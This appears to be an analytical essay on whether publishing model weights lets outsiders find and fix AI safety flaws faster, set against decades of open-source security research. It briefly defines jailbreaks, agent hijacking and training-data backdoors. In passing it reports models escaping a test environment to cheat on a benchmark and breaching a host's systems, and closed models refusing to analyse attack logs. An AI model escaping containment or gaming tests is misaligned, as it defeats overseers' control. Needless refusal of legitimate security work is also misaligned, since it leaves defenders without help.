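# Does releasing model weights get safety flaws found and fixed faster? The many-eyes argument and the record so far

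## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some developers of AI models publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. They often defend this on safety grounds, arguing that many outsiders can then examine a model, so its flaws are found and fixed sooner than if the company kept the weights private. This many-eyes argument comes from open-source software, where programmers know it as Linus's law. It surfaced again in the summer of 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models with public weights and American technology companies responded with an open letter defending such models.

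### What an outsider can do with a model

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts each one slightly, over and over, on a very large body of text until the predictions improve. Afterwards the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

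The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface, which lets their own software send it text and receive replies. They can find many flaws by asking it questions. But the company can see those questions, block the user, filter out bad answers before anyone reads them, and replace the model overnight. A researcher may therefore be unable to reproduce a problem a few days after finding it, with no way to tell whether the model or a filter changed.

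An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever has the file can ask the model as many questions as they like without the developer's permission, leave out the filters, and keep the same copy for years to repeat a test. They can read the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, and a program can use those numbers to search for inputs that make it fail. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. They usually do not get the original training data. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says that users can download and change Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model of August 2026, but lack some of the ingredients that went into it. For that reason, many people object when companies call such models "open source", as Meta does.

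A safety flaw here is a behaviour that could harm users or other people and that a user would not expect from the developer's account of the model. Four kinds come up often. In harmful compliance, the model helps with something its safety training should make it refuse, such as planning an attack; an input that causes this is a jailbreak. In agent hijacking, an AI agent working through someone's email or documents follows instructions that an attacker has hidden there instead of doing its user's task. In hidden bias, the model slants or withholds answers on certain subjects without telling the user; political censorship is the best-known case. Insecure output is mostly code. The model writes a program that works but contains a security vulnerability, and a programmer installs it.

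This list leaves out the well-known problem that anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune a model until it refuses nothing. That is a real drawback of publishing weights, but it doesn't take many inspectors to discover, so it provides little evidence about whether many inspectors find flaws faster.

### The claim as developers have made it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He distinguished unintentional harms, such as a model giving bad health advice, from intentional ones, where someone misuses a model. He applied the scrutiny argument only to unintentional harms, writing that open systems should be safer because they are more transparent and "can be widely scrutinized", and that open-source software had been more secure for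 the same reason. For intentional harms, he argued instead that large institutions with access to the same technology could keep smaller bad actors in check.

That limit narrows the claim considerably. The claim still covers hijacking, hidden bias and insecure output, which are unintentional because the person running the model wants none of them, but it excludes most harmful compliance, because the person typing the jailbreak wants the harm. So Zuckerberg never promised in his letter that scrutiny would help with the flaw safety testers look for most often.

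The industry letter of 24 July 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has no such limit. The signatories wrote that open models allow vulnerabilities to be "discovered and remediated across many teams", and that a broad community of researchers can examine the models' behaviour, develop safeguards and improve them over time. They too appealed to open-source software. They wrote only that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety, and they granted that released weights pass out of the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They did not explain how a fix would reach a copy that nobody can trace, and they cited no flaw in an AI model that outsiders had found and somebody had then fixed.

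The word "vulnerabilities" is also ambiguous. It can mean flaws in the model itself or flaws in other software that people find with the model's help. The two claims are easy to confuse, and the letter's sentence about many teams comes directly after a passage about defenders needing strong AI to fight off attackers who have it. If a security team uses an open-weight model to patch its servers, that shows the model is useful, but not that anyone has inspected it.

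Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, repeats the scrutiny argument less directly than the 2024 letter and again applies it to software in general. The essay bases safety mainly on a "balance of power", meaning that no single company or government should hold the strongest systems alone. The scrutiny argument appears under cybersecurity, in a passage quoted in PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Zuckerberg argues there that widely used open-source systems have the better security record because more people can spot weaknesses and strengthen the code, and because moving to the newest and safest version is easy. This covers the discovery, repair and uptake of fixes, but not for AI models specifically. Zuckerberg's example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, which used open models to patch vulnerabilities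 after a break-in. According to Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models then refused to analyse the attack logs, and Hugging Face turned to open models that it could run itself. The incident is a good argument for having open models available, but it provides no evidence about flaws in those models.

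Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg reasoned that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal AI agents, developers will have solved the problem of making agents serve each person's interests. This scrutiny comes from ordinary users observing how agents behave, so the reasoning would apply equally to closed agents. On biological and chemical weapons, he asked for extra humility and did not appeal to scrutiny. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, it called open releases "part of how safety work advances across the field" and said the model had received extra safety training because open weights raise their own considerations.

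The most direct contradiction came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops closed models. He denied ever having sought a ban on open weights and agreed with much of the industry letter, but rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite at least as likely because, he argued, weights held by outsiders are hard to guard or monitor and the developer cannot withdraw them. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tested before release to settle whether open ones carry more risk. Such testing would measure how dangerous a model is at release, not how quickly its flaws are found and fixed afterwards.

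### Who signed, and what they sell

Nvidia's copy of the letter lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The count reached 77 within three days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists about 270 organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is not listed, and neither are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, the Chinese developers whose releases had set off the dispute or led the field. Their absence from a letter about American leadership is no surprise, but it means that the companies making the safety argument don't develop the models it would most need to cover. Lambert (2026),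 in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that without two American releases that October, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked ahead of the best Western one.

Most signatories had commercial reasons to sign. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) lists several: more freely available models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, firms such as Replit that build products on other companies' models get those models more cheaply, and OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Anthropic's scepticism also suits its business, because its revenue depends on selling access to closed models. These interests have no bearing on whether the many-eyes argument is true, but they explain why both sides could assert so much without producing data. They are also a reason to check a developer's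 claim that outside scrutiny helped against the dates when flaws were found and fixed.

Meta is one example. In 2024 Zuckerberg explained that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise novel safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta then turned to closed models that it charged for. It returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, interpreted the return partly as an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models had fallen short of its rivals'. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), agreed with nearly everything Zuckerberg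 now said about open models but still attributed it to Meta's losing the race.

If outside scrutiny makes models safer, the most capable models should benefit most from it, so Meta's caution in July 2025 seems odd. Meta could fairly reply that its worry about superintelligence concerned misuse, which the 2024 letter had treated separately from the scrutiny argument, and that Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that a large enough jump in capabilities might make open release unsafe. Still, the episode suggests that the expected benefits of outside scrutiny never decided whether Meta released a model.

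### Five steps from release to repair

The claim has several parts, all of which must hold. *Risk Perception and Trusted Computer Systems* (Wilson, 2004), a master's thesis on open-source software, splits the software version into two parts, that many people can examine the code and that somebody quickly repairs whatever they find. It helps to divide the claim about AI models further, because it can fail at more points.

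1. Outsiders get access. Publishing the weights seems to settle this, but large models need large machines. Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, and the desktop in question is a pair of top-end Apple computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Those without the hardware can rent the model from a hosting company, which gives them more or less what they would have had with a closed one.
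2. Enough skilled people look. Downloads are not inspections; most people who download a model want to use it. Peter Neumann, a veteran security researcher at SRI International, told eWeek that if everyone has the same bad skills, "all the eyeballs in the world" will not help.
3. The finders publish what they found or report it to the developer. Someone who discovers a reliable jailbreak can also keep it, use it or sell it, and in that case wide access has helped the wrong people.
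4. Someone repairs the flaw. Usually that means the developer, who can publish corrected weights or fix the problem in a successor release. Outsiders can fine-tune a repaired version themselves, or write a filter to run around the model.
5. Users adopt the repair. With a closed model the developer changes the version on its own servers and everyone has the fix at once. With an open-weight model each user must fetch the new file, and so must everyone who runs a derivative, a model that someone made by altering the original or training on its outputs.

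The share of flaws fixed in practice is the product of the shares that get through each step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of a model's flaws get through each of the first three steps, so that outsiders can reach, find and publish about 86% of them. If developers then repair 30% of those, and half of all users adopt each repair, the average user has repairs for about 13% of the original flaws. Outsiders publish most of the flaws in this example, but most remain in the models people use. Contests, audits and published jailbreaks provide evidence only about the early steps, so they cannot by themselves show that anyone is safer.

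### What would tell the hypotheses apart

There are three competing accounts of the record. The optimistic account is that outsiders find flaws in open-weight models sooner than anyone finds comparable flaws in closed models, and that the flaws then get fixed. The sceptical account is that outsiders don't find them sooner, either because few qualified people look or because querying a closed model through its interface works nearly as well. The third is that outsiders find many flaws but few get fixed. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the recent founding letter of a Linux Foundation project, describes a similar problem in open-source software, where AI tools are finding flaws faster than maintainers can patch them.

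The claim can be tested mainly by measuring time to discovery and time to fix. Time to discovery runs from the day a model becomes publicly available to the first published finding of a given flaw, and time to fix runs from that finding to a repair. On the optimistic account, both are short for open-weight models. If the sceptic is right, time to discovery is about the same for open and closed models released in the same period. If flaws are found but not repaired, time to discovery is short, while time to fix is long or, if no repair ever comes, has no end. Averaging time to fix over only the repaired flaws would make developers look faster than they are, so the share of flaws fixed by a set date, say six months after publication, is a better measure.

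Raw counts of findings are nearly useless for comparing models. If one model has forty published jailbreaks and another has four, the first may be worse, or more people may have examined it. Models with more users also attract more testers. A fair comparison requires matching models by date, capability and number of users, and checking both for the same flaw. It also has to account for what the developer already knew. If a company disclosed a weakness on release day, an outsider's demonstration a week later counts as confirmation rather than discovery.

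Many published flaws in open-weight models were found by typing questions and reading answers, which anyone could have done with a closed model. Evidence that releasing the weights helped has to come from findings that depended on them, such as a test run without the developer's filters, an attack computed from the model's internal values, or a result that someone reproduced a year later on an identical copy. Prize money can also confound the comparison. When a developer pays for a search, as OpenAI did with a public contest on its open-weight gpt-oss models, the prize may explain the findings better than the openness does, and a company can also offer prizes for breaking a closed model.

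It can be hard to tell whether a report led to a repair, because later models tend to be better at most things and a flaw may shrink in a successor release without anyone having acted on the report. The strongest evidence is a statement from the developer that names the outside finding and describes the change the developer made. Without such a statement, one can run the same test on both versions and check whether the publicised flaw improved more than similar flaws that nobody had publicised. Uptake can be measured by how often the old version is downloaded after the repair appears and how many derivatives are still built on it.

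The cleanest test would be to release the same model first through an interface only and then with open weights. Meta came close with Muse Spark 1.2, which was available as a closed model by 10 August 2026 and followed by the weights of an open version on 15 October. Researchers could compare the flaws outsiders found through the interface before the weights were released with those they found afterwards. The comparison is somewhat less clean because Meta gave the open version extra safety training, and because its testers could build on flaws already found in the closed version.

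## What the record of open-source software shows

Researchers have had more than twenty years to test the many-eyes argument on open-source programs, whose source code (the text that programmers write) anyone can read. Their results support the argument less than the industry letter and Zuckerberg's essays assume, and the support they do give is mostly for fixing flaws rather than finding them.

### What Raymond meant by a shallow bug

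The American programmer Eric Raymond wrote "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997. He named the idea Linus's law in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. He was explaining the success of Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds had built with volunteers over the internet, sometimes releasing a new version of its core, the kernel, more than once a day. By contrast, most developers thought that a program of that size needed a small team and rare releases, which Raymond compared to building a cathedral.

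On this account, a deep bug takes a few dedicated people months to track down, while a shallow one is quickly obvious to somebody. Depth depends partly on who is looking. Raymond conceded that extra testers may not make the hardest bug any simpler for the main developer. But each tester uses the program differently and has different tools, so adding testers raises the chance that one of them will find that bug easy. He gave no formula, but the reasoning is that of repeated trials. If each person has an independent chance *p* of spotting a bug, the chance that at least one of *n* people spots it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the chance is 63% for a hundred people and above 99% for five hundred. If nobody in the crowd could recognise the bug, *p* is zero and the size of the crowd makes no difference.

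Torvalds objected to Raymond's original wording because the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it. He thought finding the problem was harder. Raymond accepted the correction but held that both steps usually happen fast.

His evidence was that Linux worked. If the law were false, he reasoned, a kernel changed by so many people should have collapsed under undiscovered bugs. That is decent evidence about bugs that make a program crash or misbehave, because ordinary users run into those. A security vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, and it may cause no trouble until someone does, so someone has to go looking for it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), noted the common belief that this makes vulnerabilities harder to find.

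Companies nevertheless used the law to make claims about security. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"* quotes a white paper that Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, commissioned from the security firm TruSecure. The white paper credits the security benefits of open-source software directly to its openness, an idea it calls the "many eyeballs" theory. Microsoft was a competitor with its own reasons to object, but extending the law from crashes to vulnerabilities did need evidence.

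### How long vulnerabilities went unnoticed

If people search a program and fix the vulnerabilities they find, fewer should remain and new ones should turn up less often. Rescorla looked for this decline using software reliability models. In the simplest one, the rate of discovery at time *t* is *N b e*^(−*bt*), where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities at release and *b* is how quickly people find them. He could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for years, which would mean that the searching had not noticeably reduced the number remaining. Of the four operating systems he examined, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0 showed no convincing decline. Red Hat Linux 6.2 did, though he saw other possible explanations for it. FreeBSD was open source and Windows NT and Solaris were not, so openness did not distinguish the systems that showed a decline from those that didn't.

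Rescorla's database often gave the wrong date for when a vulnerability entered a program. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided this problem by examining the code history of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers put security first. Starting with the May 1998 version, they traced each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years to the release that introduced it. They found that 87 of the vulnerabilities (62%) were already in the May 1998 version, and half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

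They did find a decline, from 58 reports of original vulnerabilities in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using their best-fitting model, they estimated that the expected rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become more secure with age.

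So scrutiny worked on OpenBSD, but slowly and under favourable conditions. OpenBSD's developers had audited its security extensively before the study period began. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking for flaws or for how long, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest. Because they studied no closed system, they could not tell whether the developers would have done as well without outsiders reading the code.

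Another way to test the law is to check whether code that more people work on has fewer vulnerabilities. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams did this for the Linux kernel in 2009, and their result did not support Raymond's claim. According to the summary in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (Millar, 2022), files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times as likely to contain a vulnerability as the rest. Meneely's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the figures behind a similar comparison. It covered 10,454 kernel files that developers had changed over 16 months, 284 of which later turned out to be vulnerable. Among files with at least nine developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others. These heavily shared files accounted for only 9.5% of the vulnerable ones,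 however. Meneely found the same association in the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

His explanation was "too many cooks in the kitchen", meaning that people who make scattered changes without coordinating introduce mistakes. The data fit other explanations too. Vulnerable kernel files had gone through 14.2 changes on average, against 4.0 for the rest, and code that changes a lot tends to have more faults whoever writes it. More importantly, Meneely could count only the vulnerabilities that somebody had found, and he acknowledged that he could make no claims about the others. If busy files also get more inspection, some of their extra vulnerabilities were found because more people looked, as Linus's law predicts, and the quiet files may have just as many flaws, still unnoticed. The comparison also covers people who write code, who are not necessarily the people who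 check it.

Favato, Ishitani and colleagues studied projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in *Linus's Law* and found support for Raymond's view of programming flaws in general. Their finding is closer to what Raymond claimed than to the security claim that AI developers have borrowed.

### How open and closed products compare on repair

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, made one of the fuller arguments that openness speeds up repair. They distinguished a system's security, the number and severity of its vulnerabilities, from its exposure, the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the code adds no vulnerabilities, but it raises exposure for a while because attackers can see the existing ones. They argued that security improves in the long run because users can find and patch bugs themselves and share the patches, and because developers write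 more carefully when they know strangers will read their code. Users of closed software have to wait for the producer to fix it, and the producer may have lost interest or gone out of business.

Hoepman and Jacobs reported that patches for open-source software came out almost twice as fast as those for closed software, which would halve the time users are vulnerable. They took this often-repeated figure from a 2001 article by Brian Witten, Carl Landwehr and Michael Caloyannides. Hoepman and Jacobs contributed the reasoning, and they included the main objection to it, that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone qualified will read it.

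Schryen (2011) made the broadest direct comparison in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* He collected the published vulnerabilities of eight open and nine closed products and searched vendors' websites and security databases for patches. He chose widely used products with counterparts in the other group, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. In the median open product, 17.6% of the published vulnerabilities still had no patch in early 2009, compared with 30.4% in the median closed product.

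| Type of software | Open product | No patch | Closed product | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2 | 20.4% | Internet Explorer 7 | 66.2% |
| Email | Thunderbird 1 | 5.5% | Outlook Express 6 | 65.2% |
| Web server | Apache 2 | 26.3% | IIS 5 | 48.2% |
| Office | OpenOffice 2 | 21.1% | Microsoft Office 2003 | 4.0% |
| Operating system | Debian 3.1 | 14.5% | Mac OS X 10.2 | 6.7% |
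| Database | PostgreSQL 8 | 12.0% | Oracle 10g | 12.7% |

Open products look better in the first three rows, where every closed product is Microsoft's. In the other rows they do about the same or worse. Microsoft made six of the nine closed products, so the gap between the medians is largely a gap between Microsoft and everyone else. Microsoft itself patched nearly every vulnerability in Office but left two-thirds of those in Internet Explorer unpatched. Schryen concluded that patching depended on the vendor's policy, not on whether the product was open source. However, he found that no open product was neglected as badly as the worst closed ones, which is the best evidence in his data for the many-eyes argument.

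He found no difference in discovery between open and closed products. In 12 of the 17 products, open and closed alike, vulnerabilities came to light at a steady rate over the years. The median severity was 5.7 out of 10 for open products and 6.8 for closed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. He did not measure time to fix, because the database's disclosure dates were too unreliable. Instead, he measured the share of flaws that had a patch by a certain date, which can't confirm or refute the claim that open-source patches come twice as fast.

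### Why openness might help attackers just as much

Anything that helps defenders find a vulnerability also helps attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued mathematically that, under reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally.

The argument starts from the observation that in large programs, after testers have worked for time *t* and removed each flaw they find, further flaws turn up at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Testing for time *t* then removes only as many flaws as testing for *t*/λ would with open code, so someone who could read the source of the tested program would find flaws at the rate λ*K*/*t*. The attacker can't read the source either, so the attacker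 works λ times more slowly and finds flaws at the rate *K*/*t*. This is the same rate as with open code, whatever the value of λ.

Some people took this to mean that open systems are never safer than closed ones, which Anderson (2005) called a misinterpretation in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The result is a baseline, and the useful question is which of its assumptions fail in a particular case.

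The argument assumes that the same λ applies to attackers and defenders. Hoepman and Jacobs thought that closing the code slows defenders more, because attackers have tools for taking apart a finished program without its source, whereas users who find a flaw in closed software can't repair it. The argument also assumes that defenders spend the same time *t* whether the code is open or closed. Openness helps defenders if publication draws in many new honest testers, but hurts them if it mainly draws in attackers while everyone else assumes that somebody has already checked. A third assumption is that a flaw is gone once testers find it. In practice a vendor may decide that a patch is not worth the expense, particularly, as Schryen observed, when its customers bear most of the cost of an attack and its competitors behave no better.

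Rescorla raised a more basic doubt about whether honest people should publish vulnerabilities at all. Publishing one sets off a wave of attacks on machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch, which does damage *C*pub. If the finder says nothing, there may be no attacks, but with probability *p* a criminal will find the same flaw, exploit it secretly, doing damage *C*priv, and eventually cause the public wave as well. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if *p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) is greater than *C*pub. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p* has to be above 80%. Rescorla saw little sign that searching depleted the pool of vulnerabilities, so he doubted that *p* was anywhere near high enough.

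Ozment later found that different people do tend to rediscover the same vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, and argued for disclosure. Rescorla's calculation also leaves out the possibility that publicity pushes vendors to write better software, for which he said there was no good evidence. Still, it shows how much the benefit of finding a flaw depends on what users do afterwards. If everyone installed patches immediately, *C*pub would be close to zero and publishing would nearly always be right.

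### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL is an open-source library that a large share of the world's web servers use to encrypt traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature for keeping connections alive, but the code didn't properly check the length of incoming messages. An attacker could state a false length and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory in reply, possibly including passwords or the server's private key. Although the code was public and the mistake was simple, the project didn't announce and fix the flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, until 7 April 2014, just over two years after the release.

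Almost nobody had been reading the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the richest companies in the world relied on it. The following February, Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) reported a speech in which Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, asked why such damaging flaws kept turning up if the law was true. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said. On this defence, the law applies only to code that people actually read, and few people read most open-source code.

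Neel Mehta at Google and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon, all professionals, found Heartbleed independently at about the same time. This is slight evidence against Rescorla's guess that rediscovery is rare, since a criminal could equally well have been the third to find it.

The second case involved deliberate sabotage. xz Utils is a set of compression tools present on most Linux systems. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes and eventually became a co-maintainer, while other accounts pressed Collin to hand over more of the work. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

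Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed while testing database software that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. The compromised versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used versions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

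People have used this case on both sides. Freund could trace an odd delay to the responsible code because everything involved was open, whereas the user of a closed product would probably have ignored a slow login. But he was not inspecting xz, and an attacker who had written faster code might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Part of the backdoor appeared only in the packaged release, so even a careful reader of the public code repository would not have seen all of it. Openness also gave the attacker a way in, through the ordinary process by which volunteers earn trust. Hoepman and Jacobs mention an earlier attempt, in November 2003, when Linux kernel developers spotted a backdoor disguised as error-checking code. Unlike xz, which had one tired maintainer, the kernel had many experienced people watching its changes.

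### What AI-assisted searches found in 2026

In 2026 AI systems became good enough at reading code to find many flaws that people had missed. In January OpenSSL's developers published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE, a security start-up, reported that its AI system had found all twelve. Some of the faulty code dated from the late 1990s, and the flaws had gone unnoticed even though OpenSSL had received far more money and attention since Heartbleed.

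In April Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The same search found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The OpenBSD flaw must have been in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it is not among their 140. As they said, their median lifetime of 2.6 years was a lower limit, because they could count only vulnerabilities reported by 2005. The unreported flaws were the hardest for human reviewers to find, so leaving them out made the reviewers look better than they were.

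Both companies sell AI systems and publicised their oldest and most striking finds, so these ages are not typical. But the maintainers accepted the flaws as real and patched them. The flaws had survived in some of the most carefully watched open-source code, which suggests that Raymond's *p* was tiny for certain bugs, even with thousands of potential readers.

The searches also give the many-eyes argument some late support, because openness let anyone with a capable model examine OpenSSL or OpenBSD without asking permission. Attackers with similar models can examine them too, so Anderson's symmetry applies again, and whoever searches first gains the advantage. Fixing flaws is now slower than finding them, contrary to what Torvalds told Raymond. When Anthropic announced its results, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities its model had found were still unpatched.

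### When the law held

Raymond described contributors who cared enough about Linux to use it, learn how it worked and attempt a fix. He thought anyone who got through those filters was likely to have something useful to offer. A library that programmers install without much thought has few such contributors, however many copies are in use. The quality of the reviewers also seems to matter more than their number. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Vulnerabilities were more common where more people had reviewed a change and less common where the reviewers had experience with security. Changes that already look risky may attract more reviewers, but the finding is still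 hard to reconcile with the view that the number of reviewers is all that matters.

Maintenance that nobody volunteers to do has to be funded. After Heartbleed, technology companies contributed to a Linux Foundation fund for neglected projects, which let OpenSSL hire more developers. Google and the OpenBSD team made their own versions of the library, BoringSSL and LibreSSL, instead of waiting for the original to improve. Outsiders can do the same with any open-source program if its maintainer won't accept a fix, but maintaining a separate version for years takes a skilled and patient team.

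The last condition is that users install the fix. Rescorla noted that many machines were typically still vulnerable months after an announcement, and that owners moved faster only when an attack was spreading quickly, as with the Code Red worm of 2001. Heartbleed made headlines around the world, but updating nearly stopped after the first month, with about half of the affected servers still vulnerable. Robert Graham, a security researcher who scanned the internet for them, found about 600,000 when the flaw became public, 318,000 a month later and 309,000 a month after that. Updating is harder still when a program contains someone else's library, because users may not know the library is there. Millar wrote that applications commonly include thirty or more libraries, and that most companies had no reliable way of learning promptly about a new vulnerability or its patch.

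Hoepman and Jacobs limited their case for openness to general-purpose computers. They warned that different considerations may apply to software inside other devices, which owners often can't easily update. The same caution is reasonable for model weights, which nobody can correct by editing a faulty line.

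## How scrutiny of model weights differs from scrutiny of source code

Scrutiny by many people can help a software project because they can read the source code, trace a bug to particular lines, fix it with a small edit and send that edit to the project's maintainers. Weights differ from code on all four points, most of all on repair, which is also where open-source software had the better record. But anyone who has the weights can run tests that closed interfaces rarely allow.

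### Reading code and querying a model

Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run. Anyone who read the right OpenSSL file before 2014 could have noticed the missing length check that caused Heartbleed. A file of weights holds billions of numbers, none of which stands for a rule such as "refuse to help with weapons". Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, compared open-source software with the most open language models, whose developers publish the training data and training code as well as the weights. Even for these models, they saw no clear link between weights and behaviour that would let a reviewer predict one from the other.

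Weights are therefore closer to a compiled program, the translated form of source code that a computer runs, than to source code itself. According to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), some users of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, classify them that way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise compares open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, and reserves the comparison with open-source software for models whose data and code are also public. Outsiders can still find flaws, since Schryen saw no difference between open and closed products in how vulnerabilities came to light. But they will mostly find them by using the model, which anyone can also do with a closed one. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a team that tested the programming ability of 26 open and closed models through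 prompts alone.

Querying a model can reveal a flaw without revealing its cause. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, gives the example of models that overuse the word "delve". The overuse may come from a large amount of formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders who can't see that text can only guess.

Publishing the training data would narrow this gap but not close it. The data for a leading model is too large for anyone to inspect closely, and studies that Zingg and colleagues reviewed needed only a few doctored documents to plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Outsiders also cannot check that the published data produced the published weights. They can often rebuild an open-source program from its code and compare the result with the released version bit by bit, a check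 that could have exposed the xz backdoor. But training a model twice on the same data gives different weights, and one run costs too much for almost anyone to repeat. Methods for verifying a training run have worked on models with around a billion weights, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

### Bugs and tendencies

Heartbleed was in every copy of the affected versions, and the same malformed message triggered it every time. A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can get a safe answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. One harmful answer shows that the model can fail, but not how often it does or whether the cause is anything more than an unlucky random choice of words.

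Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 answers to a certain kind of medical question. A tester who asks 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If the developer then halves the rate, confirming the improvement takes roughly 9,400 answers from each version, by the usual statistical standard of an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. By contrast, a programmer who adds a missing length check to source code can test the fix with one message.

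A systematic flaw is a pattern across many inputs, so finding one takes both variety and repetition. Several studies that Zingg and colleagues cite found that harmful requests succeed more often in languages that are scarce in the training data. A single success in one such language would not establish that pattern. A large crowd helps because, as Raymond argued, each tester brings something different, and people who together speak a hundred languages will try things that a company's own testers would not. But they can do this through a chat window, without access to the weights.

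There is often no specification to settle whether a model's answer is a fault. One tester may report a refusal as censorship while another considers it proper caution. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) separates discrete bugs, such as interface glitches and leaks of user data, from complex safety problems that arise unpredictably and that developers themselves understand poorly. Discrete bugs are ordinary software faults in the code around a model, so Linus's law should apply to them as well as it does anywhere. For instance, some models on Hugging Face have come with malicious loading scripts, which a reviewer can spot by reading the code. Jailbreaks, agent hijacking and hidden bias are among the complex problems.

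### Repairing a model and sending the repair back

Most software patches change a few lines, and a reviewer can read the change and work out what else it affects. The weights that produce a model's bad answer also help produce its good ones, so a developer who adjusts them has to retest the whole model. Zingg and colleagues reported that cheap repairs, such as fine-tuning a model to drop a behaviour, are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. They argued that only retraining from scratch is certain to remove a vulnerability, and that costs too much to do after every report. Even a model trained on harmless data can produce something harmful, because it generates new text each time.

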